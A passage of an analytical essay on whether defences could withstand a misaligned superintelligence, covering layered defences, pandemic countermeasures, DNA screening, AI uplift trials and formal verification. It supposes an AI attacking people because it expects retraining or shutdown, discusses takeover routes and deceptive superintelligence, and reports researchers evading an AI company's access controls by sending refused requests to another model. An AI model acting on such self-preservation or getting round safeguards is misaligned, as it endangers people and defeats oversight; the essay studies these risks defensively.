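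*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches a less hopeful result about AI in computer security. It compares how much insecurity an extra unit of offensive AI adds with how much an extra unit of defensive AI removes. The defender may begin with the advantage, but offensive AI also reduces the value of defensive AI, and a defender who has invested more has more to lose. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, however, a flaw stays fixed once the defender has found it. The two results may therefore apply to different defences. Software repairs should last, while an AI that watches for intruders could lose its value as attackers learn to fool it.

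A big company could reach the safe end of the curve long before a small hospital does. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at organisations that lag behind in security, and observes that there are already more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. On that part of the curve, extra capacity on both sides benefits the attacker first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools also spread between the sides, so software that helps a defender find flaws can help an attacker find them too.

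### Is there one balance to improve?

Buterin's wider proposal, defensive acceleration or "d/acc", is to speed up technologies that favour defenders. A 2026 criticism is that its supporters wrongly treat the offence-defence balance as a single property of a technology or of the world. Each balance is between a particular attacker and a particular defender, with particular aims, and improving one balance can make another worse.

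Imagine that country A has to spend three pounds on an invasion for every pound that country B spends on defence, while B has to spend only one pound to invade for every six that A spends on defence. Relative to the other's spending, each country finds defending twice as expensive as attacking, so each has a reason to strike first, even though defence seems to have the advantage if you look only at the first ratio. Or suppose that a third country has a biological weapon that it never dared use on A because the disease might spread back. If A closes its borders with impenetrable walls, using the weapon becomes safer.

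The basic point isn't new, since Garfinkel and Dafoe also define a balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. It is a stronger objection to general talk of "defensive technology" than to filters meant to stop a terrorist's virus, because the attacker and defender can't switch roles in that case. They could switch in a conflict with an AI, because people might want to attack the AI's servers before it acted, and secure software would protect those servers too.

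Partial progress on defence may even be harmful between states. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then build large arsenals and fight large wars. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be quicker and smaller.

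History offers only limited reassurance. Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes, partly because death rates in war show no clear long-run trend. The LessWrong discussion *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* suggests that this is because defenders respond when attacking gets easier, provided they have enough time, intelligence and resources. A superintelligence might leave them short of all three. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that a people wiped out while attackers briefly have the advantage gains nothing if the balance later recovers. It adds that a state which invents a weapon usually needs a defence against it, because rivals will copy it. But an AI that no longer needed human workers could poison the atmosphere without much danger to itself.

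### Layers that fail together

Defenders often make up for unreliable measures by using several in a row, so that an attack has to get past them all. Five independent layers that each fail 20 percent of the time let through about 0.03 percent of attacks (0.2⁵). Safety engineers compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack gets through only if the holes in every slice line up.

The result holds only if the layers fail independently. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the attacker can use one shared flaw to defeat all five layers, perhaps because all five run on the same operating system. The failure rate then rises to about 5 percent, more than 150 times the rate for independent layers, and adding another five layers with the same flaw would hardly change it.

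*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about methods for aligning AI. Ten methods that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if their failures coincided perfectly. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven possible causes of failure and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. They often advise preferring a method that fails for different reasons, even if it fails more often. In the example with five layers, adding a sixth that fails half the time but doesn't share the flaw would cut the overall failure rate from about 5 percent to 2.5 percent.

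An intelligent attacker makes matters worse because it will look for the shared flaw. A layer that failed in 20 percent of random tests might fail every time against an attacker that had studied it.

### Routes that each lead to a takeover

An attacker's task gets harder with each added layer of defense and easier with each additional route to catastrophe. If there are five separate routes and defenders have a 95 percent chance of closing each one, the chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. To bring that down to 1 percent, they would need about a 99.8 percent chance of closing each route.

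This reasoning underlies the "single domain theorem", which Barten and Martin stated in 2025. If attackers can win in one domain, such as biology or hacking, and that is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails, however strong it is elsewhere. "Theorem" overstates the result, because the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that one victory is enough. The hard part is finding out whether victory in any one domain would be enough.

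Barten and Martin's own example leaves room for doubt. An AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. They describe this as a short sequence that defenders must interrupt. But persuasion is only one of the steps, and better security at the weapons site could stop the plan even if the AI could persuade anyone. They themselves favour layered defence, while calling the overall balance uncertain.

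### Can a strong defence make up for a weak one?

Buterin took the opposite view in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The interviewer raised an argument by the computer scientist Wei Dai that AI would speed up research in many directions at once, and that a single direction favouring attackers might be enough to cause extinction. Buterin replied that one domain favouring attack "isn't a failure condition", since domains that favour defence can compensate. Cannons made castles obsolete, he said, but it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

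The cannon example shows that defenders can recover over the centuries, but that recovery comes too late for the people attacked before it. Buterin partly accepts this. He thinks technology may end up reasonably favourable to defence, but calls the transition difficult and doesn't know how much room for error there will be.

He also gave a better example, saying that fixing computer security would disable every scenario in which a superintelligence relies on hacking. A well-defended domain can protect a poorly defended one when an attack has to succeed in both.

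Securing one step of an attack helps much less if the AI has another way to complete it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an AI has designed a virus that would cause a catastrophe in 90 percent of cases if released, and its only way to make the virus is to take over an automated laboratory. If good computer security leaves it a 5 percent chance of doing that, the chance of catastrophe is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 percent. Now suppose it could also try to persuade a technician to make the virus, with a 50 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one method works is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5 percent, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 47 percent. Perfect computer security would lower that only to 45 percent.

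A strong domain can therefore compensate for a weak one when the weak one is only one step in a plan and the attacker can't avoid the strong one. It can't compensate when the weak domain offers a complete route of its own. Secure software can't cure a patient, for example, and an air filter can't stop an intruder from shutting down a power grid. Buterin's claim and the single domain theorem are compatible, but they imply different priorities. Defenders should strengthen the steps that most attacks need if attacks share steps, but start with the worst-protected route if the routes are separate. If four routes each have a 95 percent chance of being closed and a fifth has only a 50 percent chance, the chance that at least one is open is 59 percent. Raising the first four to 99.9 percent reduces that only to 50 percent, while raising the fifth to 80 percent reduces it to 35 percent.

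### The classes compared

The table applies the five tests to an AI that is somewhat more capable than the best human experts and has modest resources of its own. Entries marked J are judgements based on the reasoning above. The others are based on the named source, whose evidence may be a model or an opinion rather than a measurement.

| Test | Pathogens | Intrusion into computers | Persuasion | Missiles |
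|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which side has the cost advantage? | Attack at present, according to one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Attack at first, then defence once defenders can find most flaws (Garfinkel and Dafoe) | Unknown (J) | Attack, increasingly so as both arsenals grow (Garfinkel and Dafoe) |
| Can defence work without recognising the attack? | Yes, if the pathogen is airborne (J) | Yes, by removing flaws in advance (J) | Only in part, for example by requiring several people to approve a decision (J) | No, interceptors need a target (J) |
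| Is complete protection possible in principle? | Not for a whole population that shares air, food and water (J) | Yes, for a fixed set of flaws in one system (Garfinkel and Dafoe) | No (J) | Doubtful (Garfinkel and Dafoe) |
| Which side acts faster? | The attacker, unless defences are already in place (Amodei) | Depends on how quickly defenders make repairs (J) | The attacker, if it builds trust before anyone notices (J) | The attacker, who chooses the moment (J) |
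| Can people survive a partial failure? | Often, if transmission stays low enough (J) | Usually, but perhaps not if the system controls weapons (J) | Usually, unless the people deceived hold great power (J) | Depends on the warhead (J) |

On these tests, computer intrusion looks the most defensible and persuasion the least. A more capable attacker would change some of these assessments more than others, because it could find new ways to deceive a detector but could not add flaws to a program that defenders had already repaired. Amodei also thinks the balance between attack and defense may be more manageable in computer security than in biology, and he hopes defenders can keep up with AI attacks if they invest enough.

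Amodei divides the dangers differently, asking what a national security adviser should fear if a "country of geniuses" appeared in a data centre. His five categories are an AI that acts on hostile aims of its own, people who use AI for destruction, people who use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change. The first three differ in who is behind the attack, so the same virus could belong to the first category or the second. An air filter would work equally well in either case, but rules that stop an AI from helping terrorists wouldn't stop an AI with its own reasons for making a virus. Mass unemployment, part of his fourth category, doesn't fit in the table because it needs no attacker.

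## Can people be protected from engineered pathogens and other physical weapons?

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Measles, among the most contagious diseases known, has an R0 of roughly 12 to 18. If protective measures push the number below 1, each round of infection is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. At 0.8, 100 cases lead to 80 more, then 64, and the total never passes 500. If the number stays above 1, cases multiply until people change their behaviour or too few people are left to infect.

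### Buterin's arithmetic

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that defenders could reduce the R0 of every existing airborne disease, the average number of people each infected person infects in a population without immunity, to below 1. He suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, immediately telling people they are infected so that they isolate might cut it threefold, and generally strengthening the immune system in the airways might cut it 1.5-fold. Together these measures would cut transmission 18-fold, near the top of his range of "10-20x". A disease with an R0 of 15 would then die out, because that number would fall to about 0.83.

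A tenfold cut, the bottom of Buterin's range, would not be enough, because it would lower an R0 of 15 only to 1.5, and an outbreak can keep growing while that number is above 1. Buterin offers the three factors as rough illustrations that are not based on a trial or model, but he also thinks much better results are physically possible.

The calculation also assumes that everyone has all three protections. If each one reaches a random half of the population, and people mix evenly, cleaner air cuts average transmission only to (1 + 1/4)/2, or 62.5 percent, of its previous level. The same formula gives 67 percent for detection and 83 percent for immunity. Multiplying the three figures gives about 35 percent, a 2.9-fold reduction.

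| Share of people each measure reaches | Reduction in spread | An R0 of 15 falls to | Share of people eventually infected | An R0 of 3 falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 5.2 | 99% | 1.04 |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 2.1 | 81% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.4 | 48% | 0.3 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.83 | Almost none | 0.2 |

The fourth column, for the disease with an R0 of 15, comes from the standard formula z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where z is the share infected and R is the reduced reproduction number. The formula assumes that nobody does anything further. Half-coverage would slow the disease a great deal, with one case leading to about 700 after four rounds of infection instead of about 50,000, but nearly everyone would still catch it eventually. To stop it, each measure would have to reach about 97 percent of people. Half-coverage is almost enough to stop a disease with an R0 of 3.

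Partial adoption therefore protects well against moderately contagious diseases but poorly against highly contagious ones, which a capable designer would presumably prefer. Uneven adoption protects even less. If the same half of the world gets all three protections and the other half gets none, spread falls only 1.9-fold, from an R0 of 15 to about 8.

Participants in the debate disagree about whether people would install these defences in time. Buterin grants that many of his measures look unrealistic on a short timeline today, but answers that *AI 2027* describes a world with a booming robot economy. Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, replied in a LessWrong discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He accepted that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, including bioweapons, if a rival company had an aligned superintelligence, but feared that a rival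 six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, another participant, thought a six-month delay seemed fine, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. Yudkowsky observed that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast defences prepared in advance.

An attacker could also design a pathogen to evade these measures. Cleaner air does not protect against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects. If a virus evaded both the tests and the strengthened immunity, only cleaner air would slow it, and the fourfold reduction would lower an R0 of 15 to 3.75. Buterin expects tests that read unfamiliar genetic sequences to catch even several pathogens released together. Such tests would also make it much harder for a pathogen to spread undetected for long.

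Even so, releasing many agents at once helps the attacker. *AI 2027* describes the release of a dozen. If defenders had a 95 percent chance of controlling each one, and the chances were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one escaped control. A low R0 limits only the spread after a release, not the number of people infected directly. At an R0 of 0.83, each person infected directly leads to about five further cases, so an attack that initially infected a million people would end with about six million cases.

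### Lamps and filters in care homes

The best recent evidence on Buterin's fourfold figure comes from care homes, and so far it is discouraging. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, researchers tested ultraviolet lamps, which inactivate microbes, in the common spaces of homes for older people, randomly assigning when each zone would have them. They recorded 596 infections over 211,952 bed-days. Infection rates did not differ significantly within the study's cycles, but a model of all the cycles together showed 12.2 percent fewer infections with the lamps, a 1.14-fold reduction. Replacing Buterin's fourfold figure with this one would bring an R0 of 15 down only to about 2.9.

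Newer lamps use far-UVC, a shorter wavelength that is safe for skin and eyes within legal exposure limits, so they can run in occupied rooms. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, followed 635 residents of 12 Danish homes for six months. Ten homes had no far-UVC lamps, one had them in its common rooms, and one had them in both common rooms and residents' rooms. The rate of infections that needed hospital treatment was 86 per 10,000 resident-days in the ten homes without lamps, 10 in the home with lamps only in common rooms, and 59 in the home with lamps in both.

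The lamps may not have caused the 88 percent drop in infections. The homes were not assigned at random, and infections fell less in homes with more lamps. The home with the largest drop cleaned its common rooms daily, while the home with the most lamps cleaned them weekly. The count also included urinary infections, which do not usually spread through the air. Kristensen and colleagues, whose affiliations include the lamps' manufacturer, call the results preliminary until a randomised trial confirms them.

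Air filtration has been tested in a larger trial. In *Cluster randomized controlled trial (RCT) of Air Filtration to prevent Respiratory Infections*, researchers randomly assigned 43 care homes to receive portable filters for bedrooms and communal rooms and 47 to make no change, and 1,158 residents took part. Their final paper, *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, reports no evidence that the filters reduced respiratory infections, outbreaks or hospital admissions. Two earlier reviews had reached the same conclusion about private homes and offices.

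Yet both technologies do clean air. In one laboratory study that Kristensen and colleagues cite, lamps about as bright as theirs removed as many airborne bacteria as replacing a room's air 35 to 184 times an hour. Cleaner air may not lead to fewer infections because residents also infect one another by touch, and a machine in the corner can't do much about the air between two people talking face to face.

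These trials tested partial installations against ordinary winter illnesses among frail people, so they don't rule out a fourfold cut from much more thorough coverage of homes, schools, offices and trains. But neither of the two randomised trials, one of ultraviolet lamps and one of filters, found a cut close to that size. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices to decrease the incidence* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a randomised French trial in which each nursing home spends time both with and without lamps.

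### Early warning, vaccines and masks

Monitoring can warn people before hospitals fill up. Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage, or in samples from arriving travellers, and look for sequences that are growing more common. An ordinary PCR test finds only the sequences it was designed to detect, so finding a new pathogen requires broader sequencing and a way to tell a threat from the harmless microbes in every sample.

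A warning is more useful the more time it leaves to respond. If infections double every four days, one case could become 8 billion in about 130 days, ignoring the slowdown as fewer people remain to infect. Monitoring that raises the alarm when one person in a million is infected leaves about 80 days before everyone is infected. Monitoring that raises it at one in ten thousand leaves about 53 days, so making the system a hundred times more sensitive gains less than four weeks.

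Even with the longer warning, developers would struggle to produce a vaccine in time. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to go from a published genome to authorisation. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut that to 100 days, but manufacturers would then have to produce billions of doses. Splitting Infinity's *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, an optimistic blog post, proposes saving time with trials that deliberately expose volunteers to the disease. It suggests that early detection, clean air and fast vaccines together could all but eliminate pandemics.

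Combining these defenses matters more than any one of them. If cleaner air and isolation stretched the doubling time from four days to eight, the 80 days would become 160, enough time for a 100-day vaccine to arrive while most people are still uninfected. Lamps and filters that only slow a disease could therefore still save most lives, if a vaccine is possible and somebody can make it.

Protective equipment can help the person who wears it even if there is no vaccine and few other people wear it. An American N95 mask must stop at least 95 percent of the particles in a standard test, though air leaks around the edges if the mask fits poorly. A stockpile of good masks could keep power, water and food workers on the job during an uncontrolled outbreak, but it has to exist beforehand, and people have to know when to put the masks on. The case for monitoring, masks and faster vaccines rests much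 more on this kind of reasoning than on trials against a deliberate attack.

Amodei supports work on all these defences, but writes that "our expectations on the defensive side should be limited." He thinks much of the damage will usually come before people can organise a response. Until technology changes this, he expects the main protection to be safeguards that prevent an attack. Buterin would reply that the air systems should already be running when an attack comes, so the two differ more about how much protection people will install in advance than about biology.

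### Checking orders for DNA

Someone who builds a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA, which many laboratories buy from specialist companies. These companies can compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences and refuse the matches, but at present many don't, or do it badly. Amodei wrote in early 2026 that no US federal rule required them to screen orders, and cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

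A legal requirement to screen DNA orders would close the easiest route, but perhaps not for long. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls DNA synthesis a critical control point between a design on a computer and a living thing. It also warns that screening has relied heavily on similarity to known threats, while AI can produce sequences that work like those threats but look different. On one benchmark, AI agents already beat the median human expert at tasks that included evading screening. Laboratories also increasingly own benchtop machines that make DNA, so they don't need to order it from a seller.

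Screening can miss threats it does not recognise, so it is probably most useful against terrorists with ordinary skills and least useful against a superhuman designer, the attacker at the centre of this debate.

### How much does AI help people make pathogens?

AI models know more about biology than their measured usefulness in a laboratory would suggest. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. AI models also help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered more than 17 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for novices with only the internet.

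In a laboratory trial, however, beginners with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly gave 153 beginners either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, they attempted harmless tasks that model parts of the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

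People with AI did get further through most of the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by working at a bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that frequent wrong advice from the models was another cause. On one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41 percent. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025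 result is a poor guide to what a beginner could do now.

Others had already doubted that inexperience offers much protection. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and cite a terrorist who taught himself complex chemistry. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills.

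Newer evidence is limited. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how well the company's AI model and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, helped novices write plans for an attack. The trial was too small to reach statistical significance, and the company has only begun laboratory trials. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the 2025 trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

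Evidence from actual users suggests that skilled scientists are a greater concern than beginners. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers, several of them in state-supported programmes, got around the company's access controls to use Claude for work that could be used for medicine or weapons. When Claude refused requests from one group's software, the software sent them to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists meant harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. But it says that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

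AI has designed complete viruses that infect bacteria, and researchers have grown them. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody has published a case in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and confirmed. Trials with beginners are weak evidence of a hostile superintelligence's skill, because it would not need a tutor. They are still relevant because, until it had its own robots, it would depend on people or somebody's automated laboratory to do the physical work.

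### Mirror life and small drones

Buterin excludes two weapons from his argument about pathogens, one of which is mirror life. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. Their amino acids are left-handed and their DNA is right-handed. Chemists make individual mirror-image molecules as medicines because they last longer in the body. A whole bacterium made of mirror-image molecules could be dangerous, because immune systems might not notice it and perhaps no enzyme on Earth could digest it.

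Amodei describes a worst case in which mirror organisms crowd out all other life. In 2024, a group of scientists warned against creating them. According to an accompanying technical report, mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within "the next one to few decades". An AI far more capable than today's might shorten that time, though how hard they would be to create and what effects they would have are both very uncertain.

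Some of Buterin's defences would still work against mirror bacteria. Filters stop particles by size, and ultraviolet light should damage mirror DNA as it does ordinary DNA. But R0 describes spread from person to person, and a bacterium that multiplied in soil and seawater would not need people to spread, nor could anyone filter the air of a whole continent. Buterin answers that mirror life could not deliver a sudden, clean victory and that it is easier to see how to defend against it. The first point is plausible, since the organisms would take time to spread, but an attacker that doesn't eat or breathe could wait. He gives no argument for the second. Preventing anyone from making mirror life looks much more promising than trying to survive it.

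Armed drones are the other exception. Amodei imagines that a powerful AI could coordinate millions or billions of them into an army that might be unbeatable. Software for coordinating armed drones is already under development on a small scale. Anthropic found that a freelance team in Russia had used Claude to write code for a swarm whose drones could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team had tested the code in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards.

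Drones, unlike germs, don't copy themselves. Somebody has to build each one, so a swarm large enough to hunt everyone would require factories that other people could see and bomb. Screens, nets and closed buildings also stop small drones without having to identify them, although jamming a drone's radio achieves little if it needs no instructions. *Splitting Infinity* observes that drones have so far produced stalemate on the battlefield rather than quick conquest, but in those wars both sides could manufacture them. Nets and walls would only delay defeat by an AI that already ran most of the world's factories, as in *AI 2027*.

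### Mass death and extinction

How good a defence has to be depends on what it is meant to prevent. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how he and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that no AI could conclusively threaten extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that even launching every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors.

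They did not rule out extinction. They concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100 percent lethality, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. It could also make the planet uninhabitable by secretly manufacturing a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide. To do either, the AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, get people to help and hide it, and keep working after society had collapsed.

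These obstacles make it harder to cause extinction but give little reassurance about lesser disasters. A disease that infected 99 percent of people and killed half of them would leave about 4 billion dead and a similar number alive. Remote islands and sealed shelters are worth having to guard against extinction, but they would hardly reduce that death toll, while clean air and vaccines could reduce it greatly. Survival also doesn't guarantee control, because 800,000 scattered people could not take back a world run by machines.

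### Would likely failure deter an AI?

Buterin's hope that a likely partial failure would deter a powerful AI makes sense if the AI weighs its prospects before attacking. Let c be the value that the AI places on its current position, w the value of complete success and f the value of a failed attack. Attacking pays only if the probability of success is greater than

(c − f)/(w − f).

If an AI values its present position at 80, total control at 100 and a failed attack at 0, it would attack only if its chance of success were above 80 percent. An AI that values its position at only 20 would attack at any chance above 20 percent. A powerful AI that expected people to retrain it or shut it down soon would also place little value on its position, so it too would attack at low odds.

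How much the AI loses by failing matters just as much. Suppose an attack kills most people but leaves some alive in filtered buildings, unable to hurt the AI in return. That partial failure might be worth 70 to the AI, and the chance of success it needs to justify attacking would drop from 80 percent to 33. Air filters reduce the chance of success but don't punish a failed attempt, so deterrence also requires survivors who can switch off data centres or fight back.

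The blog The Course Correct, which argues that no single offence-defence balance exists, doubts that defensive technology will deter much. It is mainly concerned with states, which have at least one reason for restraint that an AI lacks: a disease may spread back to their own people. Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably look more like "a messy war" than the swift killing in *AI 2027*. He still finds the outlook grim once a company and a government trust a deceptive superintelligence, because by then it is both more skilled than its opponents and in a stronger position.

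Deterrence also has to last, because an AI that judged its chances too low one year could use its good position to gather factories, allies and knowledge, then attack once its chances had improved. Consensus-1, the AI in the story, waits until 2030. Filters, masks and vaccines might delay such an attack, but only while people kept improving them at least as fast as the AI improved its ability to get past them.

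## Can computer systems be made safe from a superhuman attacker?

Ventilation systems and disease monitors run on software, so an AI that could break into them could switch them off before it released a virus. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin accepts that his argument that humanity could survive pathogens fails if the attacker can hack every country's or city's defences at once. Computer security therefore also matters for defending against the other classes of danger.

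### One flaw or all of them

A defender has to find every flaw, write a fix for each one and install the fixes on every machine, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw. Buterin acknowledges that many security professionals consider true security hopeless. In their view, people can at best repair flaws quickly and stockpile some as a deterrent.

Buterin thinks the end state favours defence. As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders win once they can find every flaw, and a developer also has the advantage of seeing the code first. If good bug-finding AI is openly available, the developer can run it on every change and fix what it finds before release, so an attacker with the same AI finds nothing. Suppose programmers introduce 50 serious flaws a year. Checking that catches 90 percent of them lets five through each year, while checking that catches 99.9 percent lets one through every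 twenty years.

The argument depends on the developer having a tool about as good as the attacker's. Buterin grants that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws in the short term. Even if the developer has fixed hundreds of flaws, an attacker with a stronger AI could get in through one that the developer's AI missed.

Buterin also argues that a superintelligence should be able to write secure code. *AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If even they could not write secure code, he argues, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks secure code is impossible. But the copies in the scenario work for the misaligned AI, and even if someone else wrote secure software, every hospital would still have to install it.

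Buterin expects some flaws to survive because programmers will misunderstand what people want, and others because companies that make unimportant software would rather add features than improve security. He thinks neither kind would let an attacker take over "the thing keeping us alive".

### How a proof works

Defenders facing a more capable attacker need a method that does not depend on finding flaws before the attacker does. Formal verification comes closest. It uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification.

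Imagine a hospital pump that gives a patient painkillers on request, up to 200 units a day. Its program keeps a running total, T, which starts each day at 0. When the patient asks for r units, the program checks whether T + r is at most 200. If it is, the pump delivers the dose and adds r to T. Otherwise it refuses.

A tester might try a dozen requests and still miss an error. Suppose the program stores each number in one byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so a sum that passes 255 starts again from 0. If T is 150 and the patient asks for 110 units, the true sum is 260, but the computer gets 4. Because 4 is less than 200, the pump delivers the dose and the patient receives 60 units too many.

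An engineer who wanted a proof would first specify that the day's total never exceeds 200. The engineer would then have to show that this is true at the start of the day and that no request can make it false. The first part is easy, because T starts at 0. The second part fails, because the computer's sum is not always the real sum, and the engineer would find the bug by working out why the proof fails.

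Comparing r with 200 − T instead fixes the problem. If T is between 0 and 200 before a request, then 200 − T is too, so it fits in a byte. If r is at most 200 − T, then T + r is at most 200 and also fits in a byte. If r is larger, the pump rejects the request and T stays the same. In both cases the total is still within the limit after the request, so it stays within the limit after any number of requests.

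A computer could test this small program on every combination of T and r, because there are only about 51,000. If T and r were 64-bit numbers, a common size in modern computers, there would be about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations. That is far too many to test, but the proof would not need to be any longer.

Proofs about real programs are much too long for people to check by hand, so a proof checker does it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that engineers have verified the checker too, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing. An AI of modest ability, or one that nobody trusts, could therefore write a proof that a program has no flaw for a superintelligence to exploit.

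### What a proof leaves out

A pump that refused every request would also meet the specification. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that verified the seL4 operating system kernel, warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The engineer could add that the pump must deliver any dose within the limit, but this would not protect a child if someone had set an adult's limit. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions.

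One assumption is that the hardware behaves as its description states. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) relied on a standard formal description of RISC-V processors and found a bug in it. They could correct the description, but a real chip may also differ from it because of a manufacturing fault or tampering. Buterin therefore wants manufacturers of critical hardware to design production lines so that people can verify the result.

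A program can also leak secrets without violating its specification. The time or electricity a calculation uses may depend on the secret data. Engineers call such leaks side channels, and a proof can rule them out only if its model includes time or electricity.

A proof also does not prevent mistakes or misuse by people with access. A nurse with permission to change the pump's limit can still change it by mistake, for money, or because someone tricked them.

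Customers also need to know how much of a product a proof covers. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* described five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Cryspen responded with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification.

### From twenty person-years to a few weeks

For decades, verification took so much labour that hardly anyone used it. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do, and has only about 8,700 lines of code. Verifying it took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Trustworthy Systems gives about 25 person-years for the whole project, including design and programming, and thinks repeating it would take less than 10.

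In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported much faster verification in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that many other programs reuse). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

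The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library enormous numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements that no input below 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

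Claude's proofs cover many more programs than the seL4 proof but establish less about each one. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification describes and nothing else. Claude proved that certain parts of each library do not crash when modeled on a simplified computer that does one thing at a time. A library with such a proof could still accept a forged signature. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, because the software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

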